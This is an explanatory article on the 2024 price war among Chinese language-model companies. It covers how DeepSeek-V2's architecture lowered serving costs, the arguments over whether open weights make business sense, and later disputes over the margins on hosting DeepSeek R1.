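# The 2024 price war among Chinese language-model companies and the debate over open weights as a business

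## The price cuts of May 2024 and what made them possible

In May 2024 at least seven Chinese companies cut the prices of their large language models, the software behind chatbots, or released new models at a small fraction of the usual price. DeepSeek, a young company financed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, started the price cuts on 6 May when it released DeepSeek-V2. It charged 1 yuan, about 14 US cents, for every million tokens (roughly 750,000 English words) that a customer sent to the model. By 22 May Zhipu AI, ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, iFlytek and Tencent had followed, some with discounts of more than 90% and some with free models.

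DeepSeek had also published the V2 model itself. Anyone with enough hardware could download it and run it without paying DeepSeek, as The Decoder's *DeepSeek-V2 is a Chinese flagship open source Mixture-of-Experts model* reported. One way to earn money from such a model is to run it for customers, but the price of that service had just fallen close to zero. People in the industry have since argued over whether giving a model away still makes business sense at such low prices.

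### What the companies sell

A language model takes in and produces text in tokens, each usually part of a word. *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024) puts 1,000 tokens at about 750 English words for OpenAI's ChatGPT. Chinese companies divide text differently. ByteDance counted 2 million Chinese characters as 1.25 million tokens, according to *ByteDance surprises AI rivals with ultra-low-cost Doubao model* (Dong, 2024), while Alibaba's guidance equated one token with one character or word. Prices per token are therefore only roughly comparable between companies.

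Most business customers reach a model through an API, a paid connection that carries text from the customer's software to a model on another company's servers. Running a trained model to answer these requests is called inference. *大模型为何纷纷降价* (吴 and 崔, 2024) explains that vendors bill input (the tokens a customer sends) separately from output (the tokens the model returns) because the two use different amounts of computing. A model can process a whole question at once but has to generate its answer one token at a time, so output usually costs more.

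A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training. A company releases a model with open weights when it publishes them for others to download and run. Chinese companies usually call this "open source". Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a service, before subtracting research, training and general salaries. A seller who charges 1 yuan for tokens that cost 0.6 yuan to process has a gross margin of 40%, but may still lose a lot of money after paying its researchers.

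### Sixteen days of cuts

When DeepSeek released V2, it charged 1 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. At the time, Baidu's best model, ERNIE 4.0, cost 120 yuan per million tokens, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. Zhipu was next to cut prices, lowering GLM-3 Turbo, its entry-level model, from 5 yuan to 1 yuan. KrASIA dates this cut to 11 May, while *Baidu Follows Alibaba's Steep LLM Price Cut* (Chen and Zheng, 2024) dates it to 13 May. Zhipu left its stronger GLM-4 at 100 yuan. A second round of cuts on 5 June included the GLM-4 line, but TechNode's *Zhipu AI announces second price cut in a month* (2024) still listed the most advanced version at 100 yuan per million input tokens.

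ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was the first large company to price a leading model at DeepSeek's level. On 15 May it launched Doubao Pro for business customers at 0.8 yuan for input, according to South China Morning Post's *TikTok owner ByteDance launches low-cost Doubao AI models for enterprises* (2024). The nearest guide to the output price is the 2 yuan listed for the model's successor in *doubao-1.5-pro-32k-250115*, a page from the reseller OhMyGPT.

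Alibaba responded on 21 May by cutting the input price of Qwen-Long, a model for reading very long documents, to 0.5 yuan. It cut prices on nine models in all, according to Le in *Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance heat up price war in China’s AI market*. About four hours later Baidu made two models free. Pandaily's *Baidu Announces Two Main Large Models Will Be Available for Free* gives their previous prices. On 22 May the speech-technology company iFlytek cut its prices, according to Zheng (2024) in *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War*. Tencent did the same within hours, and Futu's *Tencent's big deal join the war* lists the old and new prices for most of its models. The start-up 01.AI was among the companies that did not join in, and it kept its Yi-Large model at 20 yuan.

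Prices in the table are in yuan per million tokens, and 0 means free. The earlier prices of Hunyuan-standard-256k are calculated from the percentage cuts Tencent announced.

| Date (2024) | Company and model | Input | Output | Open weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek-V2 | 1 (new model) | 2 (new model) | Yes | 吴 and 崔 |
| 11 or 13 May | Zhipu GLM-3 Turbo | 5 → 1 | no separate price reported | No | KrASIA |
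| 15 May | ByteDance Doubao Pro (32k) | 0.8 (new model) | 2 (price of successor) | No | South China Morning Post; OhMyGPT |
| 21 May | Alibaba Qwen-Long | 20 → 0.5 | 20 → 2 | No | 吴 and 崔 |
| 21 May | Baidu ERNIE Speed | 4 → 0 | 8 → 0 | No | Pandaily |
| 21 May | Baidu ERNIE Lite | 3 → 0 | 6 → 0 | No | Pandaily |
| 22 May | iFlytek Spark Lite | 0 | 0 | No | Zheng |
| 22 May | iFlytek Spark3.5 Max | 21 | no separate price reported | No | Zheng |
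| 22 May | Tencent Hunyuan-lite | 8 → 0 | 8 → 0 | No | Futu |
| 22 May | Tencent Hunyuan-standard | 10 → 4.5 | 10 → 5 | No | Futu |
| 22 May | Tencent Hunyuan-standard-256k | 120 → 15 | 120 → 60 | No | Futu |
| 22 May | Tencent Hunyuan-pro | 100 → 30 | unchanged | No | Futu |

DeepSeek-V2, which set off the price war, is the only model in the table with open weights. Sellers of closed models made most of the cuts that followed. Alibaba's nine cuts included API access to some Qwen models whose weights it had already published, but the model in its headlines was closed. A Baidu employee told Pandaily that Doubao's arrival showed closed models were becoming the mainstream.

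### The headline percentages

Alibaba's 97% figure refers to Qwen-Long's input price, which fell from 20 yuan per million tokens to 0.5. The output price fell by 90%, from 20 yuan to 2, so how much a customer saved depended on the job. Summarizing a million tokens of documents in 50,000 tokens had cost 21 yuan and now cost 0.6, or 97% less. For a million tokens each of input and output, the bill fell from 40 yuan to 2.5, or 94% less. The 97% figure is fair for the work Qwen-Long does, but it describes only the deepest of the nine cuts. Alibaba Cloud's *qwen-long*, the price page for the model, lists the same 0.5 and 2 yuan.

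ByteDance's claim that Doubao was 99.3% cheaper than the industry is weaker. Tan Dai, president of ByteDance's cloud unit Volcano Engine, compared Doubao's price of 0.8 yuan with an average of 120 yuan for comparable models, according to *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Starts Price War in China's Enterprise LLMs Sector* (Lv, 2024). But 120 yuan was the list price of one rival model, Alibaba's Qwen-Max, and *Alibaba Cloud triggers a fierce battle* (Wallstreetcn, 2024) describes the 99.3% as a comparison with that model.

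The 120 yuan price was also the top of the market. The BestHub blog post *DeepSeek* lists prices from the time of V2's launch, with Qwen-Max and ERNIE 4.0 at 120 yuan, GLM-4 at 100, and models from the start-ups Moonshot and MiniMax at between 10 and 30. The simple average for the seven Chinese rivals listed is about 59 yuan. Doubao was still far below that, but it was only 20% cheaper than DeepSeek's price of nine days earlier. The 120 yuan price may not have lasted long either, since a later Alibaba Cloud list has the April 2024 version of Qwen-Max at 40 yuan for input and 120 for output.

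Most of the free models were small ones that had been cheap already. A customer who sent a million tokens to ERNIE Speed and received a million back saved 12 yuan when Baidu dropped the charge. The same traffic on ERNIE 4.0 cost 240 yuan at that month's list price. *人工智能大模型“价格战”的原因及影响分析* (王 and 王, 2024), an analysis from the Chinese think tank CCID, found that vendors had cut the prices of general-purpose models to almost nothing but had not cut prices for high-performance and specialised models, or for training, fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) or deployment. Tencent cut the price of Hunyuan-pro, its largest model, by 70%, but only for input (Deng, *Tencent is latest Chinese tech giant to enter LLM price war*).

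DeepSeek's offer was unusual because the 1 yuan price applied to the full version of V2, the company's best model. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the price was slightly above cost. Whether his claim is plausible depends on how V2 works.

### Why DeepSeek-V2 was cheap to run

Each time a language model generates a token, it uses all the preceding text through a mechanism called attention. For every earlier token it needs a key, a list of numbers used to calculate how relevant that token is now, and a value, a list of numbers containing the information to pass on. Recomputing these at every step would waste a lot of computation, so the server stores them in the KV cache (for "key" and "value"). The cache grows with each token of a conversation and limits how many conversations a server can handle at once.

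Attention runs in several parallel copies, called heads, in each layer of a model. For each token, a standard model stores one key and one value for every head in every layer. With *n* heads per layer, *d* numbers in each key or value, and *l* layers, that makes 2 × *n* × *d* × *l* numbers per token (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025, *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*).

V2 uses a different design, multi-head latent attention. It works in these steps:

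1. In each layer the model multiplies its internal representation of a token by a matrix that squeezes it into one short list of numbers, the latent vector. The server stores this list in place of all the separate keys and values.
2. Two more matrices can expand the latent vector into keys and values for every head. The server never has to carry out that expansion, because engineers can multiply these matrices into neighbouring ones beforehand.
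3. Word order needs separate treatment. The model marks a token's position by rotating its key, and the rotation gets in the way of the merging in step 2. DeepSeek therefore gave each token a small extra key that carries only its position, which all heads share and which the server stores beside the latent vector.

In V2 the latent vector has 4*d* numbers and the extra key has *d*/2, so each token takes up 4.5 × *d* × *l* numbers, which is 2.25/*n* times the standard figure. V2's cache would be 7% as large as that of a standard model with 32 heads of the same size and as many layers. The press usually repeated a range of 5–13%, which comes from the introduction to a July 2024 interview with Liang, available in English as ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. By the same formula, that range corresponds to standard models with roughly 17 to 45 heads.

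Researchers outside DeepSeek have since obtained savings of a similar size. In *Towards Economical Inference*, Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) converted existing models to latent attention, including Meta's open-weight Llama2-7B. They retrained Llama2-7B on about 0.3% as much data as Meta had used and cut its cache by 87.5%, while its average score on six tests of common-sense reasoning fell from 60.2 to 59.0. When they also stored the cached numbers at lower precision, they shrank the cache by 92% with a loss of half a percent on a test of long texts. DeepSeek instead trained V2 with latent attention from the start, and reported better results than with standard attention. Wang and Kantarcioglu find that surprising for a method that compresses information. They suspect that the separate treatment of position explains it, but DeepSeek did not test that feature in isolation.

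A smaller cache can cut costs by letting each server hold more conversations. If a standard model needs 5 gigabytes of cache per conversation, a server with 100 gigabytes free for caches can hold 20 conversations. If each cache shrinks to 13% of that size, or 0.65 gigabytes, the server can hold about 150. At 5%, or 0.25 gigabytes, it can hold 400. The server costs the same per hour but holds roughly 8 to 20 times as many conversations, so if memory were the only limit, the cost of each would fall in proportion.

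V2 also needs less arithmetic than its size suggests, because it uses only some of its 236 billion parameters for each token. This design is called mixture of experts. In an ordinary model, every token passes through one large network in each layer, between the attention steps. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many parallel ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts that score highest for it. DeepSeek split the experts into smaller ones and used more of them for each token, which keeps the amount of arithmetic the same but allows many more possible combinations. For example, there are 120 ways to pick 2 experts out of 16, but about 4.4 billion ways to pick 8 out of 64 that are each a quarter of the size. A few shared experts process every token, so the others don't all have to learn the same common knowledge.

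The actual cost reduction was less than 8 to 20 times, for several reasons. Many rivals had already moved away from standard attention. In grouped-query attention, a common alternative, several heads share one set of keys and values, which somewhat reduces quality. A model with eight such groups stores 16 × *d* × *l* numbers per token, and V2's cache allows about 3.6 times as many conversations as that model's. Computing power is also a limit. Each extra conversation requires more computation, so spare memory doesn't help a server that has no computing power left. Short exchanges already have small caches, so shrinking them saves less memory.

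Mixture of experts also has drawbacks. Any expert may be needed for the next token, so all 236 billion parameters have to stay in memory, which takes about 470 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. A model of that size is split across several chips, and tokens have to be sent between them to reach their experts. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold them become a bottleneck and others sit idle. Wang and Kantarcioglu describe the corrections DeepSeek built into training to keep the load even, and note that such corrections can make the model slightly worse.

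### What the other companies had to work with

V2's design can explain DeepSeek's price, but it hardly explains the cuts that followed. Liang said in the interview that his team had spent months getting latent attention to work. ByteDance matched DeepSeek's price in nine days and Tencent cut its own price in sixteen days, too soon for either company to have rebuilt a model around latent attention.

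ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu had other ways to save. ByteDance credited its model's structure and hybrid scheduling, which runs different kinds of work on one pool of machines so that fewer chips sit idle. Tencent's Hunyuan was already a mixture-of-experts model. 王 and 王 report that Baidu had cut the cost of inference with its ERNIE models to 1% of the original level, and that chips were also getting cheaper. These explanations are plausible, and Fan (2024) reports in *Chinese tech giants slash LLM prices* that OpenAI had also cut prices four times since the start of 2023. But the companies gave percentages without a cost per token, and ByteDance did not even disclose how many parameters Doubao Pro had. Outsiders could download V2 and measure what it took to run, but for the closed models they had to rely on claims from the vendors, most of which also sold cloud services.

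## The argument of 2024: sound pricing or ruinous subsidy

A company that sells access to its own language model makes a profit of

*Profit = Q(p − c) − F*

where *Q* is the number of tokens sold, *p* the price of a token, *c* the cost of serving it (mainly chips and electricity) and *F* the cost of training the model. The company pays *F* once, however much it sells. Suppose it spends 100 million yuan on training, charges 1 yuan per million tokens and spends 0.6 yuan on serving them. It keeps 0.4 yuan per million, so it has to sell 250 trillion tokens to recover the cost of training.

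Open weights change this calculation, because another company can host the same model without paying *F*. A host with the same serving cost can charge 0.9 yuan and still earn 0.3. Another can charge 0.8, and so on until the price is close to 0.6. The hosts then cover their costs, but the developer has no margin left to recover its 100 million yuan.

Open models from outside China were already under this kind of pressure. *OpenAI Is Doomed?* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), an essay for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, described start-ups competing to cut prices and using venture capital to cover their losses on running models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Amazon cut its token rates for Meta's Llama 3 in four separate months of 2024, by an average of 48%, according to S&P Global (2025). But closed models became cheaper too. *Prices Tumble*, DeepLearning.AI's review of 2024, reported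 that OpenAI lowered its prices by nearly 90% between March 2023 and November 2024. Owners of closed models undercut one another when their models are about equally good, and open weights add competitors that have no training costs to recover.

A developer can still earn money if it serves tokens more cheaply than any host. If its cost is 0.6 yuan and the cheapest host's is 0.9, it can charge just under 0.9 and keep almost 0.3. It can also sell other products, such as cloud storage, to the customers a cheap model attracts. If those sales bring in enough profit, pricing tokens below cost can make sense. A well-known open model may also help a company hire good researchers, although that benefit is hard to quantify.

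### Liang Wenfeng's case for DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng relied on low serving costs and on reputation. In the July 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, he said DeepSeek kept its margin small on principle, neither subsidising customers nor making exorbitant profits. He had not expected anyone to match the price at a loss, because he believed the large companies' models cost much more to run than his. In his view, his competitors had fallen back on the internet industry's habit of burning money on subsidies.

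DeepSeek's technical claims imply a larger margin than Liang described. It claimed that one server with eight Nvidia H800 chips could generate more than 50,000 output tokens a second at its peak. That is 180 million tokens an hour, worth $50.40 at DeepSeek's output price. Patel and Nishball put the cost of such a server in China at about $15 an hour, which would leave $35.40, a gross margin of 70%. Processing input would bring in the same hourly revenue, since DeepSeek claimed to process it twice as fast and charged half as much for it.

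Both accounts can be right, because few servers run at full speed all day and the rent is the same either way. On these figures, the server breaks even at 30% of its peak output, and at 40% its gross margin is about 26%. Liang's small margin therefore fits a server running at somewhat more than a third of its peak output. However, the peak speed is DeepSeek's own figure, and the calculation leaves out salaries and training.

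Liang argued that keeping a model closed gives only temporary protection, since OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and what they had learned. He said the company lost nothing by publishing and gained respect, which made open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". He hoped that other companies would build products on DeepSeek's models while it concentrated on research.

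Publishing the weights costs a developer money if other hosts take customers it could have served at a profit. That cost was probably small for DeepSeek in 2024. Its margin was thin, and Liang said restrictions on advanced chips held the company back more than a shortage of money did. A company without enough chips to serve every customer loses little when someone else serves the rest. DeepSeek also had a hedge fund to pay for training, and Liang said selling cloud services was not its main goal. His reasoning is much less useful to a start-up that has to recover *F* from its customers.

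### Other founders on price

Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, refused to match the new prices. On 21 May, the day Alibaba and Baidu made their cuts, he told reporters that "ofo-style" discounts were a lose-lose tactic, according to a transcript on the news site Wenxuecity. Ofo was a Chinese bicycle-sharing company that used investors' money to offer rides below cost while competing with Mobike. It ran short of cash in 2018, and millions of users queued for deposit refunds. Lee compared his company's model, Yi-Large, to a Tesla, which in his view did not need to become cheaper just because other brands were cheaper. He said 01.AI would sell abroad if its Chinese rivals would rather lose all their money than let it win.

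Lee objected to companies that made up for weak technology by selling at a loss, not to low prices themselves. He expected the industry's inference costs to fall tenfold every year, which would take a model from 20 yuan per million tokens to 2 within a year if prices followed costs. He also doubted that a customer with a demanding task would care whether a million tokens cost a dozen yuan or a few. That is reasonable for someone who uses a million tokens a day, but at 10 billion a month the bill is 200,000 yuan at Yi-Large's price and 10,000 at DeepSeek's input price.

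Selling below cost can pay off if rivals give up and the survivor then raises its price. 王 and 王 of CCID saw the model companies repeating the subsidy wars over taxis, food delivery and shared bicycles. Open weights make this strategy harder to carry out, because once the survivor charges much more than the cost of serving an open model, any host can return with the same model and undercut it.

The heads of four other start-ups took a milder view than Lee at a conference in Beijing in June. Cheng (2024), in *LLM price war sees cream rise to top*, reported that Zhang Peng of Zhipu welcomed the idea of models becoming infrastructure, as cheap and available as water and electricity. Wang Xiaochuan of Baichuan thought low prices would persuade many companies that were training their own models for fear of falling behind to become users instead. He said this would save talent and money, and it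 would also leave Baichuan with fewer competitors. Li Dahai of ModelBest thought the cuts were partly marketing but expected prices to keep falling, which he considered healthy.

Yang Zhilin of Moonshot expected the industry to return to profit in the long run. He estimated that AI did perhaps 1% of the work in a typical workflow, and thought companies could avoid a price war once AI did more of the work than people. Global Times' *CEOs of China's AI startups hail rapid development in domestic market* (2024) quoted him as saying that Moonshot did not join price wars blindly. At the same event, Zhang denied that Zhipu was in a simple price war, saying that better technology had lowered its costs. That may explain the price cut for Zhipu's entry-level model, though Liang pointed out that its stronger models had stayed expensive.

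All four were talking about prices, which a company can set without deciding whether to publish its weights. DeepSeek charged low prices and published its weights, while ByteDance matched its price with a closed model. 01.AI kept Yi-Large closed and comparatively expensive but had published the weights of a smaller model, Yi-34B. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, argued for closed models, and Baidu made two of its closed models free.

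### The cloud companies' case

Tan Dai of Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud unit, argued that high prices had discouraged companies from experimenting. According to Wallstreetcn, he said that about 90% of innovation projects fail and that the price cuts had reduced the cost of trying one from 800,000 yuan to 8,000. His example assumes an enormous trial, since 800,000 yuan would buy nearly 7 billion tokens even at 120 yuan per million. It also leaves out the cost of staff and data preparation.

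In *中国大语言模型启动价格战*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2024) at the research firm Gartner predicted that the price cuts would have a very limited effect on Chinese businesses in the short term, because businesses had few options for deploying the models, were at an early stage of adoption and could not easily adjust their spending. Gartner expected businesses to move AI work from their own machines to the cloud over time.

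In 2026 Volcano Engine reported that its model services were processing 180 trillion tokens a day, more than 1,500 times the volume two years earlier, according to KrASIA's *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices* (2026). Models also improved substantially in those two years, so lower prices can explain only part of the growth. By these figures, volume in mid-2024 was at most 120 billion tokens a day. At 2 yuan per million tokens, ByteDance would have earned at most 240,000 yuan a day, so it risked very little revenue by choosing a low price.

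Alibaba Cloud's argument was also about volume. Liu Weiguang, who ran its public cloud business, said the price cuts were meant to speed up the spread of AI applications. He expected more than 10 billion API calls a day within the year. If Alibaba had handled all 10 billion calls, at 1,000 input tokens each, it would have earned 5 million yuan a day from input at Qwen-Long's new price. That is less than 2% of its cloud unit's average daily revenue in the first quarter of 2024, when the unit took in 25.6 billion yuan.

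Vendors had more to gain from the rest of a customer's cloud spending. Wallstreetcn described cheap models as bait to draw companies into Alibaba's "fishpond" of cloud services, and KrASIA called them a storefront. On Baidu's platform, for example, 王 and 王 found that customers could use some models for free but paid by usage for deployment, fine-tuning, evaluation and data management. They also thought vendors wanted to use customers' data to improve their models.

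Cloud companies had reason to look for new business. Growth in China's corporate cloud market had slowed from 15.9% in the first half of 2023 to 9.5% in the second, and China Telecom had overtaken Tencent in the rental of basic computing capacity, according to Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Bet Big on AI to Boost Cloud Business* (2024). Baidu's cloud revenue was 4.7 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2024, but only 6.9% of it, about 324 million yuan, came from generative AI. By making two small models free, Baidu risked some of its generative AI revenue to help the rest of its cloud business.

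The same reasoning can support open weights. A company that downloads a model still needs servers to run it, and Alibaba rents out servers. On 9 May, before its price cuts, Alibaba released a 110-billion-parameter Qwen model with open weights. Liu (2024) reported in *Alibaba Cloud made a big move* that Zhou Jingren, the cloud unit's chief technology officer, said the aim was to let many developers explore what the models could do. When a reporter asked whether this had increased demand for cloud services, Zhou replied that the approach was "not entirely utilitarian" and that a larger market would help the whole industry. Alibaba also expected most AI computing to take place in the cloud, where it was the market leader, so it stood to gain from that growth.

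王 and 王 compared cheap tokens to cheap mobile data in China, where the price of a gigabyte beyond a customer's plan fell from as much as 10,000 yuan to 1 yuan over successive generations of networks. Services such as WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then flourished. The comparison supports Tan and Liu Weiguang on the growth of applications, but it is less encouraging for model companies because the network operators did not own WeChat or Douyin.

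### Evidence on losses

Liang was right that some of his rivals were selling at a loss, at least on their free models. When *p* is zero, the vendor loses *c* on every token. But ByteDance charged for Doubao, and the evidence suggests it was not selling at a loss. In January 2025 unnamed sources told Jiemian News that Doubao's gross margin had stayed positive after the 2024 price cuts. TMTPost's *Doubao Model's Gross Margin Surges to 50%* (2025) carried the same report and gave a margin of 50% for the newer Doubao-1.5 Pro.

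The report contradicts Liang's guess about ByteDance, but it is weak evidence. Its sources were anonymous, and the 50% figure applies to a later model for which ByteDance had cut inference costs. Doubao could also have had a positive gross margin and still been far from recovering *F*.

Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Disruption Banking that free services and American restrictions on advanced chips would probably continue to hamper all companies' efforts to earn money from AI in China. In the formula, free competitors hold down *p* and scarce chips raise *c*, both of which shrink the margin. 王 and 王 thought start-ups would suffer most, because those that matched the cuts could run out of cash and those that didn't could lose customers to companies with a profitable cloud business. In September, Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba's cloud unit, promised further reductions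 (Chen, 2024, *Alibaba's Cloud Computing Arm to Keep Slashing AI Model Prices, CEO Says*).

### When running an open model oneself pays off

Anyone can download an open model, but most customers save money only if they use it heavily. Suppose a suitable server costs 50,000 yuan a month. The customer breaks even when the same tokens would cost 50,000 yuan through an API:

*Break-even volume = monthly cost of the server ÷ API price per token*

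At 1 yuan per million tokens, that is 50 billion tokens a month. The table shows the monthly volume at several prices from May 2024 and the average speed the server would have to sustain around the clock. The calculation uses the same price for input and output tokens.

| API price (yuan per million tokens) | Break-even volume (tokens per month) | Average speed (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
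| 120 | 0.42 billion | 160 |
| 20 | 2.5 billion | 960 |
| 1 | 50 billion | 19,300 |
| 0.5 | 100 billion | 38,600 |

The server must also be able to process that many tokens. One that averages 5,000 a second can handle about 13 billion a month. Each million then costs its owner at least 3.9 yuan, so it cannot break even at a price of 1 yuan per million. The V2 server that Patel and Nishball described is fast enough in theory, at up to 100,000 input tokens a second, but only a very large customer could keep it busy.

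If a company's 10,000 employees each use 20,000 tokens on 22 working days a month, the company uses 4.4 billion tokens a month. At 20 yuan per million tokens, the API bill would be 88,000 yuan, and running its own server would be cheaper. At 1 yuan per million, the bill would be 4,400 yuan, less than a tenth of the server's cost. The price war made open weights less useful as a way to save money, even though the weights were free. A company might still run its own model to keep confidential data in-house or to adapt the model to its needs.

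A host can fill the server by combining customers. Twelve companies of this size would use about 53 billion tokens a month, and a host whose customers work different hours can keep its machines busy for more of the day. Liu Weiguang similarly argued that cloud computing costs in general fall as more customers share equipment.

Large hosts can also afford more efficient machines. SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek R1 · 每美元性能* compares the cost of running R1, a later open model from DeepSeek, on two Nvidia systems. When each user receives 88 tokens a second, a million tokens cost $0.13 on ordinary B300 servers and $0.07 on the GB300 NVL72, a rack that links 72 chips. At 235 tokens a second, they cost $2.77 on the B300 servers and $3.27 on the rack. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of $2.65 per chip per hour, a full rack costs its owner about $137,000 a month, so few customers could justify one for their own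 use.

Higher volume lowers costs only until a host's servers are full, after which more customers require more servers. The Wire China argued in 2026 that the economies of scale behind China's success in solar panels and electric cars do not carry over neatly to AI.

### Lock-in and the freedom to change host

Low token prices draw customers to large hosts, and cloud lock-in can keep them there. Lock-in is the cost and trouble of leaving a cloud provider once a customer's data, software and contracts depend on it. For example, a customer might pay one provider 1,000 yuan a month for tokens and 100,000 for databases and storage. Switching to a rival that charges half as much for tokens would save 500 yuan a month, but if moving everything costs 60,000 yuan, the customer would need ten years to recover it. The provider can therefore sell tokens at little or no profit and earn its money on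 databases and storage.

Open weights weaken one part of this hold. A customer who has built a product on V2 can move to another host of the same model, or to its own server, without rewriting its instructions for a different model. It can also move a fine-tuned version if it has a copy of the adjusted weights. The weights of Doubao Pro and Qwen-Long were closed in 2024, so customers who left those vendors had to change models and test their products again.

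A customer that moves its model to another host can leave its databases where they are, but it then has to pay for data transfers, accept some delay and let a second company handle its data. Alibaba made its development platform compatible with LlamaIndex, an open-source tool for connecting models to a company's documents, so that customers could replace parts of their systems more easily. This reduces the work of rewriting software, but customers who move everything still have to transfer their data and wait for their contracts to end.

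## Cheap open models in 2025: who earned money from them

Prices kept falling through the rest of 2024. On 19 September Alibaba cut the price of Qwen-Turbo, its cheapest general model, by 85% to 0.3 yuan per million input tokens. The same day, it cut Qwen-Plus by 80% and Qwen-Max by 50%, and published the weights of a new model family, Qwen2.5. In December the competition moved to models that can read images. ByteDance launched one on 18 December at 3 yuan per million tokens, and on 31 December Alibaba cut the price of Qwen-VL-Max by 85% to match it.

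DeepSeek charged more for its newer models. V3, released on 26 December 2024, cost 2 yuan for input and 8 for output after an introductory discount ended in February 2025. That was twice V2's input price and four times its output price. R1, released on 20 January 2025, works through a problem in writing before it answers. It cost 4 yuan for input and 16 for output, which was still far below American prices. *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025) describes a widespread fear that DeepSeek would turn AI models into a commodity.

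DeepSeek published the weights of both models and let other companies sell access to them. By early February, Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu all offered R1 on their clouds, and Baidu made it free for a limited time. None of these hosts had paid to train R1, but people in the industry soon disagreed publicly about whether the hosts could serve it at a profit.

### DeepSeek's theoretical margin

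On 1 March 2025 DeepSeek published *Day 6*, an account of one day's traffic on V3 and R1, which reported a theoretical profit equal to 545% of costs. The table reconstructs the calculation from DeepSeek's token counts, R1's prices in dollars and an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip. "Cached" input is text that DeepSeek had already processed and stored on disk, such as the earlier part of a conversation.

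| Item | Quantity in 24 hours | Rate | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 billion tokens | $0.14 per million | $47,880 |
| Other input | 266 billion tokens | $0.55 per million | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 billion tokens | $2.19 per million | $367,920 |
| Theoretical revenue | | | $562,100 |
| Rent | 226.75 servers with 8 chips each | $2 per chip per hour | $87,072 |
| Theoretical profit | | | $475,028 |

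DeepSeek's own revenue total is $73 lower, presumably because it rounded the token counts. The profit is about 5.45 times the rent, and the gross margin, which is profit divided by revenue, is 84.5%.

DeepSeek said its real revenue was much lower. Its website and app were free, V3 cost less than R1, and customers paid less at night. It did not disclose how many tokens customers had paid for. If every token had sold at V3's list prices, which were about half of R1's, revenue would have been about $281,000 and the gross margin 69%. If customers had paid for only a third of those tokens, the margin would have been 7%, and if they had paid for less than 31%, DeepSeek would not have covered the rent. These estimates leave out salaries and training.

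The 545% is therefore what DeepSeek's servers could earn if every user paid R1's prices. It is weak evidence of the company's profit in February 2025, although the research firm Sacra gives a similar gross margin, 82.9%, for DeepSeek's API sales in the first seven months of 2026.

### You Yang's objection

Luchen Technology, a Chinese AI infrastructure company, began selling access to R1 in early February, using Huawei's Ascend chips. On 1 March it announced it would stop within a week. It gave no reason, but insiders told Sina Tech that the service cost too much to run, according to TechNode's *Luchen Technology becomes first to drop DeepSeek API over cost concerns* (2025).

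Luchen's founder, You Yang, had already argued that hosting R1 lost money. According to unwire.hk (2025), he calculated that a host selling 100 billion output tokens a day at 16 yuan per million would take in 48 million yuan a month. He estimated that it would need about 4,000 servers with H800 chips, at 450 million yuan a month, and would therefore lose about 400 million. TMTPost reported that he called model hosting perhaps the least profitable business model in China in the short term. Supporters of DeepSeek attacked him online, and he deleted his posts and apologised.

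You Yang's rent was close to DeepSeek's, at 112,500 yuan per server per month, or about $2.70 per chip per hour. The disagreement was almost entirely about speed. His servers each produced 25 million output tokens a day, while DeepSeek's averaged 741 million, about 30 times as many. On his figures, a host would break even on output alone at about 234 million tokens per server per day, a third of DeepSeek's average. He left out payment for input, which would have raised revenue by about half at DeepSeek's mix of traffic, far too little to close the gap.

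When DeepSeek published its estimate of revenue and costs, You Yang objected that traffic from its app and website kept its servers full. He said a company selling a reliable API would need an additional five times as much computing power in reserve. That would multiply DeepSeek's rent by six, to about $522,000, still slightly below its theoretical revenue. Spare capacity alone could eliminate nearly all of the margin, but a loss as large as the one he first calculated would also require much slower servers.

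### Why the same model can make or lose money

V3 and R1 have 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and use 8 of them for each token. If a server processes 32 tokens at once, each expert receives one token on average, and with 3,200 tokens, each receives 100. The chip has to read an expert's weights from memory in either case, so it processes far more tokens per read with the larger batch.

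DeepSeek had enough users to fill very large batches. It spread the model's experts over 144 chips in 18 servers to generate output, so each chip held only a few of them, and used another group of four servers to process input. It kept extra copies of busy experts to stop a few chips from holding up the rest. One group of each kind, 22 servers in all, would cost about $8,400 a day at DeepSeek's assumed rent. A host with little traffic would struggle to keep that many servers busy, and on a smaller system it would get fewer tokens from each chip.

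DeepSeek also saved work by caching 56% of its input. At the average speeds it reported, processing input took about 95 servers and generating output took about 131. Without the cache, it would have had to process 2.3 times as much input, which could have taken nearly 220 servers and raised the total rent by about half. A host benefits from a cache only when customers send it the same text repeatedly, as in a long conversation, so customers who move between hosts lose that advantage.

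Idle time matters more for a small host than for DeepSeek, which used 278 servers at its daily peak and moved some of them to research and training at night. If DeepSeek had paid for all 278 around the clock, its theoretical margin would have dropped only to 81%. A host with a sharper daily peak and no research to run on its spare servers would pay for many more idle hours.

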